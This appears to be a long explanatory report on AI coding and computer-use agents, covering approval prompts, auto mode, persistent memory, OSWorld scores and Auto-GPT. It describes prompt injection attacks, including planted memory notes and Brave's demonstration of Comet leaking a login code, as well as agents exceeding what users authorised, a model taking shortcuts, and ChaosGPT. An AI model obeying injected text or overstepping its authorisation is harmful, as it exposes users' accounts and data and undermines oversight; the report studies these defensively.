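Anthropic argued for auto mode on the grounds that people had stopped reading the permission prompts. It reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of them, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reported 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate alone is weak evidence that users weren't reading. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so they were evidently willing to refuse when they were reading.

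Many users had also reduced the number of prompts they saw. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the terminal version had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. Sixty-two percent had either used bypass mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which Anthropic recommends only for isolated environments.

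To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

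The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at stake, so developers on real projects may well be more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Still, the decline over a session is what one would expect from approval fatigue, and extra care could not easily close the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

Auto mode did less well in Anthropic's March tests, where its classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. Usually the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not authorise Claude to overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a large improvement for people who had been skipping all the prompts, but arguably a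 step back for anyone who had been checking each action carefully. It still made auto mode the default for both groups in August, while continuing to advise people to review important changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual mode for riskier work.

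OpenAI has a similar feature in Codex called auto-review. When an action needs approval, a reviewer agent decides in place of the user. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox does not change. OpenAI uses automatic approval for its own staff's work with Codex, but customers have to switch it on. Claude Code's auto mode does not require a sandbox, so it relies more on its classifier.

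Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, tried 72 prompt injection attacks ten times each on both products. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even in bypass mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time, so nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves. Automatic review mattered more for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with auto-review. OpenAI released a newer version of auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results.

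### How long agents work unattended

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median length of these stretches, which Anthropic calls turns, was about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months.

The longest turns grew much longer. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes, and by early January 2026 the same share lasted more than 45. The figure then fell slightly, perhaps because the number of users doubled and newcomers gave Claude smaller jobs. Anthropic noted that the rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. It concluded that better models were only part of the cause, and that users were also trusting the tool more and giving it harder work. Running time is an imperfect measure, since a better model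 may finish the same job sooner.

People also gave Claude more freedom as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything in advance in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used Claude Code about ten times. Anthropic thinks people change how they supervise the agent, letting it run and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible for someone watching the screen, but it can't apply to work left running overnight.

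Anthropic also looked at 998,481 tool calls made by other companies' software using its models. Software engineering accounted for nearly half. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These shares are rough because Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic could not see what happened in the customers' systems before or after them. Some calls may also have been part of simulations.

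The August figure of 25% of sessions starting in bypass mode is more recent, but it doesn't show a trend, because it measures the starting mode and not whether users approved everything in advance. Use has grown heavier. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users averaged 20 hours a week with the tool. Since August it has been harder to infer from such figures how much people trust the agent, because auto mode is now the default.

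### The Cursor browser project

In some experiments, agents have run for far longer than in ordinary use. In January 2026 Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, described a group of agents that had spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch, writing over a million lines of code in about a thousand files. The agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Lin found in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that GPT-5.2 was better at long jobs than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which tended to stop early and take shortcuts.

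Most of the difficulty was in coordinating the agents. Lin's team first gave them all equal status and a shared file in which to claim tasks. Each agent locked the file while using it, to prevent two from taking the same task, but agents held the locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents did only as much work as two or three. Removing the locks helped, but the agents then avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes. The team succeeded by giving the agents different roles. Planner agents explored the code and created tasks, hundreds of worker agents each completed one task at a time, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Each new cycle started afresh, so no single agent worked continuously through the week.

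Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said the browser "kind of works" and that the agents had run without human intervention. Goldman (2026) reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that the browser was buggy and incomplete, and that such runs were still expensive and raised security problems. Jonas Nelle, a Cursor engineer, would not have used it in place of Chrome. The project is therefore good evidence that agents could keep working on one goal for days, but much weaker evidence that anyone could yet rely on the browser they produced.

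It still came sooner than at least one close observer expected. Earlier that month, Willison had predicted that somebody would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026), a post that borrows Lin's title, he conceded that his forecast might have been off by three years.

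## Memory that lasts between conversations

A chatbot starts afresh in each new conversation, as Cursor's browser project did in each cycle. Ordinary use doesn't change a model's parameters, or weights. For each reply, the model has only its context, the text that the scaffold sends it. A chatbot seems to remember within a conversation because the scaffold resends the earlier messages each time, but a new conversation has no earlier messages to send.

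Persistent memory relies on text stored outside the model, which developers mostly supply to it through notes, searches or files. A company can train a later model on its users' chats, and OpenAI may do this unless a user turns the setting off, but ChatGPT doesn't remember individual users that way.

### Notes, searches and files

The simplest way to give a model lasting memory is a list of notes. When OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024, it gave the model a tool called "bio" for writing notes. Willison got ChatGPT to print the tool's description, in which OpenAI told the model that anything it wrote with it would appear in its context in future conversations.

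One of OpenAI's own examples is a parent who mentions having a toddler who loves jellyfish. The model calls the tool with a short note, perhaps "Has a toddler daughter who loves jellyfish", and ordinary software stores it. A week later the parent opens a new conversation and asks for a birthday card for the girl. The model then receives three things as one stretch of text:

1. OpenAI's general instructions, including the description of the bio tool
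2. All the saved notes, including the one about jellyfish
3. The request for a birthday card

This lets the model suggest a jellyfish in a party hat. But the model can't see the first conversation, so if the parent also said that the party was on Saturday and the model didn't write that down, it has no way of knowing. OpenAI conceded in *Dreaming*, a June 2026 post, that talking to a model with saved notes could feel like talking to someone who had jotted down a few things and forgotten the rest.

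Search avoids this problem by keeping the full text and fetching pieces of it when needed. OpenAI's retrieval plugin of March 2023 did this with documents. A developer loaded notes, emails or files into a vector database, which stores each passage with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The plugin also computed an embedding for the user's question and added the passages that matched it most closely to the ChatGPT session. Claude can search a user's old conversations in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the search appears in the chat as a tool call, and the answer links to the original conversations. Search can recover a detail that nobody saved, but only if the model searches for it.

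The third method suits agents, which may work on one project over many sessions. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a folder in which Claude can create, read, edit, rename and delete files. The developer decides where to store the folder. For example, if someone asks for help with a customer's complaint, Claude lists the files, opens one on customer service guidelines and learns to address customers by their first names. Anthropic automatically adds a prompt instruction telling Claude to check the folder before doing anything else and to assume that its context may disappear at any moment. For long software projects, Anthropic recommends having Claude set up a progress log and a checklist of features in the first session. Claude then reads both at the start of each later session and updates the log at the end.

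### ChatGPT's memory

The retrieval plugin came closest to persistent memory in the plugin launch, but it was meant for developers. A developer had to host it, fill its database and register it with ChatGPT, so nobody had it by default. Whoever ran it could inspect or delete anything in the database. OpenAI noted that the plugin had no effects outside the chat, and that the main risk concerned privacy and whether a developer had the right to share the data.

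OpenAI released ChatGPT's own memory to a small group of free and paying users in February 2024, to Plus subscribers in April and to free users by early September. By the standard of general availability, persistent memory dates from April 2024, about seventeen months after ChatGPT's release and a year after plugins. Memory was on by default, but users could turn it off, and they could read the notes and delete any of them. After the first test, OpenAI added a notice that appeared whenever ChatGPT changed its notes.

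On 10 April 2025 ChatGPT began to draw on all of a subscriber's past conversations. A background process that OpenAI calls dreaming selects what to remember from the chat history, so the user no longer has to give a cue such as "remember this". The change applied automatically to subscribers who had not already opted out of memory. They could still read their saved notes, but OpenAI suggested that they ask ChatGPT what it had learned from old chats.

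OpenAI rebuilt the system in June 2026 and added a summary page that users can read and correct. Free users had received a lighter version, limited to recent conversations, a year earlier. OpenAI had cut the computation needed to serve them about fivefold, and said it could not previously have offered them a version that was both good enough and practical to run, so the computation required explains at least part of their wait.

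The new system still makes many mistakes. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, recall of facts in OpenAI's own tests rose from 67.9% to 82.8% between 2025 and 2026, and following users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. Long-term accuracy, which seems to be measured with questions whose right answer changes over time, rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. In OpenAI's example of a failure, a user back home in California asks for a takeaway that is still open, and ChatGPT recommends places in Singapore, which the user had once visited.

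### Gemini and Claude

Google also started with saved notes. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini chatbot will now remember your interests and adjust its answers* reported in November 2024 that subscribers could ask Gemini to remember things about them or type the details into a "Saved Info" page, where they could view, edit or delete them. Free users began to get the page in February 2025, according to Android Authority's *Gemini will now also remember free users' preferences* (2025). That month Google also let Gemini recall subscribers' old chats, two months before ChatGPT could. Citron's *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced* (2025) explained that users could review or delete their chats, decide how long to keep them, or stop Google from storing them.

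In August 2025 Google let Gemini learn a user's preferences from past chats. Google announced in *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* that this setting would be on by default, starting with one model in selected countries. But when Google offered to connect Gemini to Gmail and Google Photos in January 2026, it left the connection off until a user turned it on.

Later, on 11 August 2025, Anthropic let some paying customers switch on a feature that searched their past chats with Claude. Anthropic spokesperson Ryan Donegan told the technology site BGR that this was not persistent memory and that Claude would not build a profile of the user (*Claude AI Can Now Search And Reference Past Conversations*). A month later Anthropic launched a feature that did remember users, starting with companies on Team plans. Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams at work* called it "fully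 optional". Users enabled it in their settings and could read and edit a summary of everything Claude remembered. Anthropic said it was expanding access in phases because memory raised new safety questions.

Those phases took less than six months. Anthropic's *Release notes* record that memory reached the first individual subscribers on 23 October 2025 and free users on 2 March 2026. In July Anthropic replaced the summary that Claude rewrote once a day with separate entries that Claude updates during a conversation. In August it extended the same memory to Cowork, its agent for office tasks. By then memory was on by default for individuals, but employees had to turn it on themselves. In most organisations created since 31 October 2026, it is on by default for employees too.

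People can now move a chatbot's memories of them from one company to another. Google's *Release Notes* describe a tool from March 2026 that gives the user a prompt to paste into a rival chatbot. The rival writes a summary of the information it has about the user, and the user copies it into Gemini. This is easy because the memories are text, and would be very hard if they were stored in a model's weights.

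### Privacy and deletion

A chatbot with memory may bring up a remark about an illness months later in an unrelated conversation. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive details, such as a user's health, unless the user asked. It now warns users that sensitive information can appear in memory if they share it. Claude leaves health, religion, politics and similar topics out of its memory by default. Since August 2026 users have been able to include them, and Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of someone with a gluten allergy who wants suitable recipes. Claude will not store criminal history, immigration status or government identity numbers even on request.

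When a user deletes a chat, any notes that ChatGPT or Claude made from it remain. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* tells users who want to remove a fact completely to delete the saved note, the chat where they first mentioned it, and every other chat, file or connected app that contains it. OpenAI may then keep a log of the deleted note for up to 30 days. The "Don't mention this again" button makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but deletes nothing. If an employer turns off Claude's memory, Anthropic keeps the existing entries. Employees can't see or delete them, and Claude can use them again if the employer turns memory back on.

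Users can also see less of what ChatGPT remembers than they could in 2024. The original list contained every saved note. The new summary can leave things out, and the panel showing which sources influenced an answer may also be incomplete. This is partly because the improved memory draws on years of chats and has no short list to show. Some users can go back to the old notes. Anthropic kept its list complete, and users can open any topic to edit or delete it. Google started giving Gemini users a similar page in November 2026, officially for adult subscribers in the United States, though Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, found it working on a free account elsewhere.

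An inspection page helps with errors as well as with privacy. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, warned that Gemini might infer from hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course that the user loves golf, when the user goes only to be with a son who plays. It might also fail to account for a divorce. Google advises users to correct Gemini when this happens, but they can do so only if they notice the error.

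All three companies offer chats that add nothing to memory, though Google keeps these for up to 72 hours. In 2025, the setting that kept a user's Gemini history also let Google use a sample of their uploads to improve its services. Users can now save their chats without contributing them to training, according to *You can now keep your Gemini history without feeding Google's training pipeline* (Bonggolto, 2026).

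### Planted memories

Memory could also let a prompt injection affect later conversations. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarise a web page that contains a hidden instruction to save a note saying the user prefers a certain online shop. If the model saves the note, the scaffold will include it in later conversations. The model would have little basis for rejecting it, since it would look like any other note about the user. This follows from how saved notes work, but it doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed.

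The notice that OpenAI added in 2024 would help against this, because a user who saw ChatGPT update its memory while summarising a web page might check what it had written. Users get no such notice when ChatGPT updates its memory in the background. Its memory can now also draw on connected apps such as Gmail, where much of the text comes from strangers. A user who gets an odd recommendation may be able to trace it to a particular email in the sources panel, but only if they are suspicious enough to look.

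Agents that keep their own files would be more exposed, because Claude is instructed to read its memory folder before it starts work. Anthropic advises developers to confine the tool to that folder, since a malicious file path could otherwise give access to other files on the machine. It also suggests deleting files that haven't been opened for a long time, but this wouldn't remove a planted file that the agent kept reading.

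Even an attack that plants nothing can do more damage when a chatbot has memory, because the context may contain private facts that the user has not mentioned in that conversation. One way to limit the damage is to keep the most valuable information out of memory, as Anthropic does with bank details. Since November 2026, some American subscribers have been able to link their bank accounts to Claude. Once Claude has used those accounts in a chat, it is supposed to save nothing from that chat and never search it later.

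## Operating a computer through its screen

Plugins, the code interpreter and memory depend on software written for models to use. But developers write most software for people, who use a screen, mouse and keyboard. In October 2024 Anthropic released a model that could use a computer the same way, and OpenAI followed with three products within a year. The first two systems to reach customers failed most of the tasks in the field's standard test, as both companies reported at launch.

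### From screenshot to click

Computer use is a tool-calling loop in which the tools are a mouse and keyboard and each call returns a screenshot. Suppose a user asks an agent to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation. The scaffold, which is ordinary software, takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the request. The model replies with an action, such as a click 300 pixels across and 540 down. The scaffold performs the click and takes a new screenshot, which the model uses to choose its next action. In OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the model also writes out its reasoning about the current and earlier screenshots before each action, which helps it keep track of a long task.

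According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, Claude works out where to click by counting pixels, and training it to count them accurately was critical. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* recommends shrinking screenshots before sending them. A developer who halves a screenshot's width and height must then double the coordinates Claude returns, or the clicks will land in the wrong places.

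An agent that operates a computer through its screen can use more software than one that relies on plugins. A plugin worked only if a company had a programming interface and chose to describe it to ChatGPT. An agent that uses the screen needs neither, because any program a person can operate already shows its state on the screen and accepts clicks and keystrokes. The agent can therefore use old office software and websites whose owners never planned for AI. The owners no longer have to agree, although they can still try to detect and block automated visitors.

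### Universe, World of Bits and ACT-1

The idea was public long before products used it. In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a platform for training AI programs to use games, websites and other software through screen pixels and a virtual mouse and keyboard. World of Bits, a 2017 project by researchers at Stanford and OpenAI, focused on web pages and included many small tasks, such as clicking the right button or filling in a short form. These programs learned by trial and error and from recordings of people. They lacked the general knowledge of language needed to understand what a button marked "Submit" was for, and they did much worse than people.

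Large language models supplied that knowledge. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, the American startup Adept demonstrated ACT-1, a model that worked in the Chrome browser through an extension. It could take one typed request and search a property site for houses or enter a record in a company's sales software. Adept never released the prototype to the general public.

### OSWorld, the standard test

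Several forecasters later predicted scores on *OSWorld*, a test released in April 2024 by a group led from the University of Hong Kong (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The test has 369 tasks for computers running Ubuntu, a free operating system. The tasks use everyday programs for browsing, email, spreadsheets and image editing, and 101 of them need more than one program.

Each task runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the testers can reset. The task often starts in the middle of a job, with files already open. When the agent stops, a script checks the final state of the machine. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, for example, the script checks the browser's cookie data to see whether they are gone, regardless of how the agent deleted them. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, usually because they ask for a feature that doesn't exist, and an agent passes them only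 by declaring that they can't be done.

The human baseline came from computer science students who had seen neither the tasks nor the software before. They completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of just under two minutes. This is a fair estimate for competent newcomers, but people who used the programs every day would presumably do better.

The best model, GPT-4, completed 12.24% of the tasks. It read only the accessibility tree, a text description of the buttons, menus and other items on the screen. Among models that worked from screenshots alone, the best score was 5.8%. Models did especially badly on tasks that involved several programs, whereas the students did about as well on those as on the rest.

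### Anthropic's computer use

Six months later, on 22 October 2024, Anthropic opened a public beta of computer use to developers, describing the feature as experimental and error-prone. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reported that the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9% on OSWorld from screenshots alone, against 7.8% for the next-best system. The model scored 22.0% when allowed more steps.

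Any developer could use the feature through Anthropic's programming interface or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, but it was not part of the Claude app. Willison (2024) pointed out in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* that developers also had to provide the computer. They ran the machine, sent Claude the screenshots and carried out its clicks. In Willison's first trials, Claude compiled a small program and installed missing software but failed to solve a Sudoku puzzle. Replit, one of the first companies to try the feature, was using it to test apps while its own coding agent built them.

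Claude had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming. It also worked from a series of screenshots, so it could miss a notification that appeared only briefly. While Anthropic was recording its launch demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped one recording and lost the footage. In another demonstration, it switched from a coding task to looking at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

Anthropic largely left approval steps to developers. It recommended a dedicated virtual machine, limited access to sensitive data and to the web, and a person in the loop for sensitive tasks, in a model card passage that Willison quoted. With the US elections two weeks away, Anthropic itself monitored election-related requests and steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and using government websites.

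Anthropic also warned that a screenshot of any web page could contain a prompt injection. It released the feature anyway, reasoning that computer use mainly let a model apply skills it already had. Future models might carry catastrophic risks, and Anthropic thought it safer to start addressing the problems of computer use while models were less dangerous than to introduce it later in a much more dangerous one.

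This was an argument for granting access early, while the model was still bad at using it. It depends on developers solving the problems they find in the meantime, and they have only partly solved prompt injection. By 2026 Anthropic had trained Claude to resist such attacks and was automatically scanning screenshots for them. But its developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, still warned that Claude would sometimes follow commands on web pages or in images even when they conflicted with the user's instructions. It advised developers to have a person confirm purchases, agreements to terms of service and the acceptance of cookies.

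In its launch material, Anthropic said its researchers were surprised by how quickly Claude learned to use other software after computer-use training on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor. For safety, Anthropic had kept Claude off the internet during this training. If the people training the model didn't expect such quick learning, outsiders could hardly have predicted its timing precisely.

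### Operator

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 as a research preview for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. Willison noted in *Introducing Operator* that the subscription cost $200 a month. Operator used a remote browser rather than the user's own computer. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) suggested using it to order groceries, fill in forms or book a campsite. Two of the partner companies, Instacart and OpenTable, had also been partners in the 2023 plugin launch.

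OpenAI built its approval steps into Operator. It handed the browser to the user to enter passwords and payment details or solve CAPTCHAs, and it took no screenshots while the user typed. It was supposed to ask before submitting an order or sending an email. On email and financial sites, a "watch mode" required the user to supervise it closely. OpenAI also trained it to decline bank transactions and high-stakes decisions, such as judging a job application, and blocked many sites that offered gambling, adult content, drugs or guns.

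The model behind Operator scored 38.1% on OSWorld, more than any earlier system but only about half the human baseline. OpenAI also published results for a few everyday requests, most of which it had tried ten times:

| Request | Successes in 10 attempts |
| :--- | :--- |
| Add a shopping list to a to-do app | 10 |
| Make a playlist of popular songs from the 1990s | 10 |
| Find a London concert hall, with detailed hints | 8 |
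| Find the same concert hall, with fewer hints | 3 |
| Find a townhouse in Seattle that meets several conditions | 3 |
| Format a short text in an unfamiliar online editor | 4 |

Ten attempts give only a rough idea of a success rate, and OpenAI chose the requests to illustrate strengths and weaknesses. The concert hall example is still informative because Operator did better when the prompt gave exact hours and told it to look in the site's filters. A user who can write that prompt already knows the site well, and so has less need of an agent.

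OpenAI trained the model to ignore instructions on web pages, to protect it against prompt injection, and added a second model that could pause Operator if something on the screen looked suspicious. In an early internal test, the first model recognised all but one of the attacks. OpenAI conceded that no system was flawless, and said it would extend Operator to cheaper plans once it was confident that the tool was safe and usable at scale.

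### ChatGPT agent

On 17 July 2025, less than six months after launching Operator, OpenAI moved its abilities into ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent and announced that the separate Operator site would close within weeks. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) offered it to Pro, Plus and Team subscribers, with business and education customers to follow. Customers in the European Economic Area and Switzerland had to wait. Pro subscribers got 400 messages a month and other paying users got 40, though they could buy more. Computer use therefore reached consumers in most of the world in July 2025, nine months after it reached developers.

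ChatGPT agent had a virtual computer with a browser like Operator's, a simpler text browser, a terminal for running code, and access to connected accounts such as Gmail. OpenAI acknowledged that the overall risk was higher than with Operator, because an instruction hidden on a web page could now lead the agent to someone's private email.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the restrictions at launch. OpenAI turned off ChatGPT's memory in agent mode so that an attacker could not extract anything from it. Code in the terminal could make only GET requests, and only for images and certain datasets. OpenAI had put the same GET-only limit on ChatGPT's first browser. The agent had to ask before buying something or sending an email, and it was supposed to refuse bank transfers. On sensitive sites, watch mode paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation.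 OpenAI wrote that it might revisit the restrictions on memory, watch mode and the terminal.

The same document shows how far the model could be trusted without these restrictions. OpenAI tested it on attacks based on those that its red team had found:

| Attack through the visual browser | ChatGPT agent resisted | Operator resisted (later version, on the o3 model) |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Irrelevant instructions on a page | 95% | 89% |
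| Attempts to extract data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% |
| Attempts to make the agent fetch private data and send it out | 67% | 75% |

The most dangerous kind of attack succeeded against the new model a third of the time, more often than against the model it replaced. These tests left out the monitors, approval steps and other defences, so real attacks would have succeeded less often. But OpenAI was clearly relying on those defences when it gave the agent to many more customers.

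The approval steps worked fairly well in testing. The agent asked for approval before every financial transaction and before 91% of all actions that required it. OpenAI considered the 91% figure an underestimate. The agent was less reliable at refusing high-stakes financial requests such as account transfers, declining 89% of them, compared with 98% for the later version of Operator.

OpenAI gave no OSWorld score in the launch post, but it reported that ChatGPT agent scored 45.5% on a spreadsheet-editing test where people scored 71.3%. This product was therefore also much less reliable than people at a common office task when it went on sale.

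### Browsers with an agent inside

Operator and ChatGPT agent each had its own browser, where the user had to log in to every site the agent needed. AI browsers removed that step by putting the agent in the browser a person already uses. Perplexity, an AI search company, released Comet in July 2025 to subscribers paying $200 a month and made it free to everyone that October. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas the same month, at first only for Mac computers. Anyone could use Atlas, but only paying customers got its agent mode.

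In Atlas, the agent could not run code in the browser, download files or install extensions, and it paused on some sensitive sites, such as banks, until the user was watching. But it could use accounts the user was already logged in to. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) said agent mode worked with the "same space, context, and data" as the user, and acknowledged that this made it a more valuable target. OpenAI had begun using reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to build an automated attacker that looked for weaknesses before criminals did.

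Researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, had already demonstrated such an attack on Comet in August 2025. They hid instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarise the page. Comet followed the instructions, found the user's email address, read a one-time login code in the user's Gmail, and posted both as a reply to the comment. The researchers used their own test account, so nobody was harmed. Perplexity later described several defences, including a requirement that Comet ask before sending an email or making a purchase.

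### How people used the early agents

OpenAI learned from the preview that many requests to Operator, an agent built to click and type, were for reading tasks better suited to another of its products, deep research. Deep research reads many web pages and writes a report but cannot operate a website. People had used plugins similarly two years earlier, when browsing caught on but the tools for shopping and booking mostly did not.

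OpenAI did not say how many people had used Operator. The Information, a technology news site, later reported that ChatGPT agent had about four million weekly users after its launch but fewer than one million within a few months. The monthly message limits and the agent's slowness would have discouraged regular use, so the decline doesn't show a lack of demand for such a product.

### Scores after the launches

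OSWorld scores rose quickly once the products were on sale. In July 2025 the researchers corrected many of the tasks and began to verify results themselves under the name OSWorld-Verified. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results. The table combines selected entries from it with the earlier figures, leaving out systems that add special coding tools to a model:

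| Date of result | Model | Score |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| April 2024 | GPT-4, reading a text description of the screen | 12.2% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at the launch of computer use | 14.9% (22.0% with more steps) |
| January 2025 | Operator's model, at its launch | 38.1% |
| July 2025 | Operator's model, on the corrected test | 31.3% |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
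| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

In December 2025, fourteen months after Anthropic's launch, an agent from the company Simular achieved the first verified score above the human baseline, 72.6%. It tried each task ten times and selected one of the attempts. By August 2026 the highest verified score was 90.2%, from an Intelligence Indeed agent that could also write code. The developers' own figures are similar, at 85.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 78.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (R&D World, 2026).

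Small differences in the table mean little. Operator's model has two scores, and the tasks had changed between the two tests. Scores also depend on how many steps the agent may take. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed every task and found that about 10% had serious errors. About 15% needed only typed commands, and in another 30% an agent could replace much of the clicking with short programs, so some of the improvement may come from better coding. Most of the tasks were simple, such as adding page numbers to a document. Epoch AI still concluded that much of the rise reflected real progress in using computers, and an increase from 15% to 86% is too large to be explained by corrections to the test.

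The simplicity of the tasks is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know whether an agent can do a job. In June 2026 XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that created OSWorld, released a harder test, *OSWorld 2.0*, with its collaborators. Its median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. One of the 108 tasks is to file an expense claim. The agent must follow a written guide, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, react to a new email that changes the task, and ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting.

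Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 83.5% on the older test, completed 20.6% of these tasks, and GPT-5.5 completed about 13%. They usually failed because they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, or didn't check their work. Misplaced clicks were rarely the cause. The models spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes.

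Newer models have already done much better. Steel.dev, which compiles such results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 as completing 41.7% of the tasks, although Anthropic had modified some of the tasks and the grading. With credit for partly finished work, the score was 77.9%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% by a similar measure on a subset of the tasks, taking about 40 minutes per task. Partial credit is useful for measuring progress, but it can reward work that is no use until it is finished, such as an expense claim that an agent fills in but doesn't submit.

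## Agents with standing access to a person's accounts

Operator and ChatGPT agent waited for a request, did one task and stopped. An agent with standing access keeps its connection to someone's email, files or shopping accounts between tasks, and can use it while that person is busy or asleep. By late 2026 people could get one by installing free software and connecting it to their accounts themselves, or by signing up for an agent that an AI company ran for them. When people set up the software themselves, no AI company decided to offer the access. This counts against the idea that developers decide what their models may do, and against any forecast that relies on it.

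### Auto-GPT

Auto-GPT appeared on GitHub on 30 March 2023, a week after OpenAI announced plugins. Its author, Toran Bruce Richards, ran a small video game company. The program was free, but users needed an OpenAI API account and paid for every request.

A user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals, such as comparing the best-selling waterproof shoes and saving a report on them. The program then repeated a cycle:

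1. It built a prompt from the goals, a list of available commands, the recent history and any older notes that seemed relevant.
2. The model, GPT-4 or the cheaper GPT-3.5, replied in a fixed format with its reasoning, a short plan, a criticism of its own work and one command.
3. The program showed the command to the user and waited for a "y". Users could also approve several commands in advance, or remove the approval step altogether by switching on "continuous mode".
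4. The program carried out the command. It could search Google, open a web page, write a file, run a Python program or start a second copy of the model to work on part of the job.
5. It stored the result and returned to step 1. Older results could go into a vector database, the kind of store that OpenAI's retrieval plugin used.

These were effectively tool calls, more than two months before OpenAI released function calling. OpenAI had not trained its models on Richards's format, but GPT-4 usually followed it when the prompt described it. One programmer outside OpenAI had given a deployed model access to the web and files, execution rights and a form of memory while OpenAI was still admitting people to plugins from a waiting list.

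By late April Auto-GPT had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub. Users star projects they like or want to find again, so the number measures interest but is weak evidence of use. Many people who tried the program quickly gave up on it.

### Why Auto-GPT seldom finished a task

*From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the agents of this period as highly fragile. A badly formatted command, a missing result or a failed tool call could disrupt every later step.

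Some simple arithmetic shows why this was so damaging. Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the agent never recovers from an error. The chance of completing *n* steps is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*:

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 10 steps | Chance of completing 50 steps |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

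Real agents sometimes notice a mistake and fix it, so the table underestimates them at any given success rate. But it shows how a model that seemed only slightly better in conversation could be far better at a long job.

Earlier results also soon dropped out of Auto-GPT's prompt, because GPT-4's standard version could read only about 8,000 tokens (fragments of text) at once. The vector database was supposed to retrieve them, but it often returned the wrong ones, and the agent would repeat a search it had already done. Long runs were expensive too. At OpenAI's prices in spring 2023, a step that filled GPT-4's context cost about 25 cents, so a run of 50 such steps could cost more than $12 and produce nothing.

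Someone soon ran a copy of Auto-GPT, called ChaosGPT, in continuous mode and made destroying humanity its first goal. It searched the web for information about powerful nuclear weapons and posted threats on Twitter. Nobody was hurt, but no company would have sold such an agent, and a single user could set one up in an afternoon.

### OpenClaw

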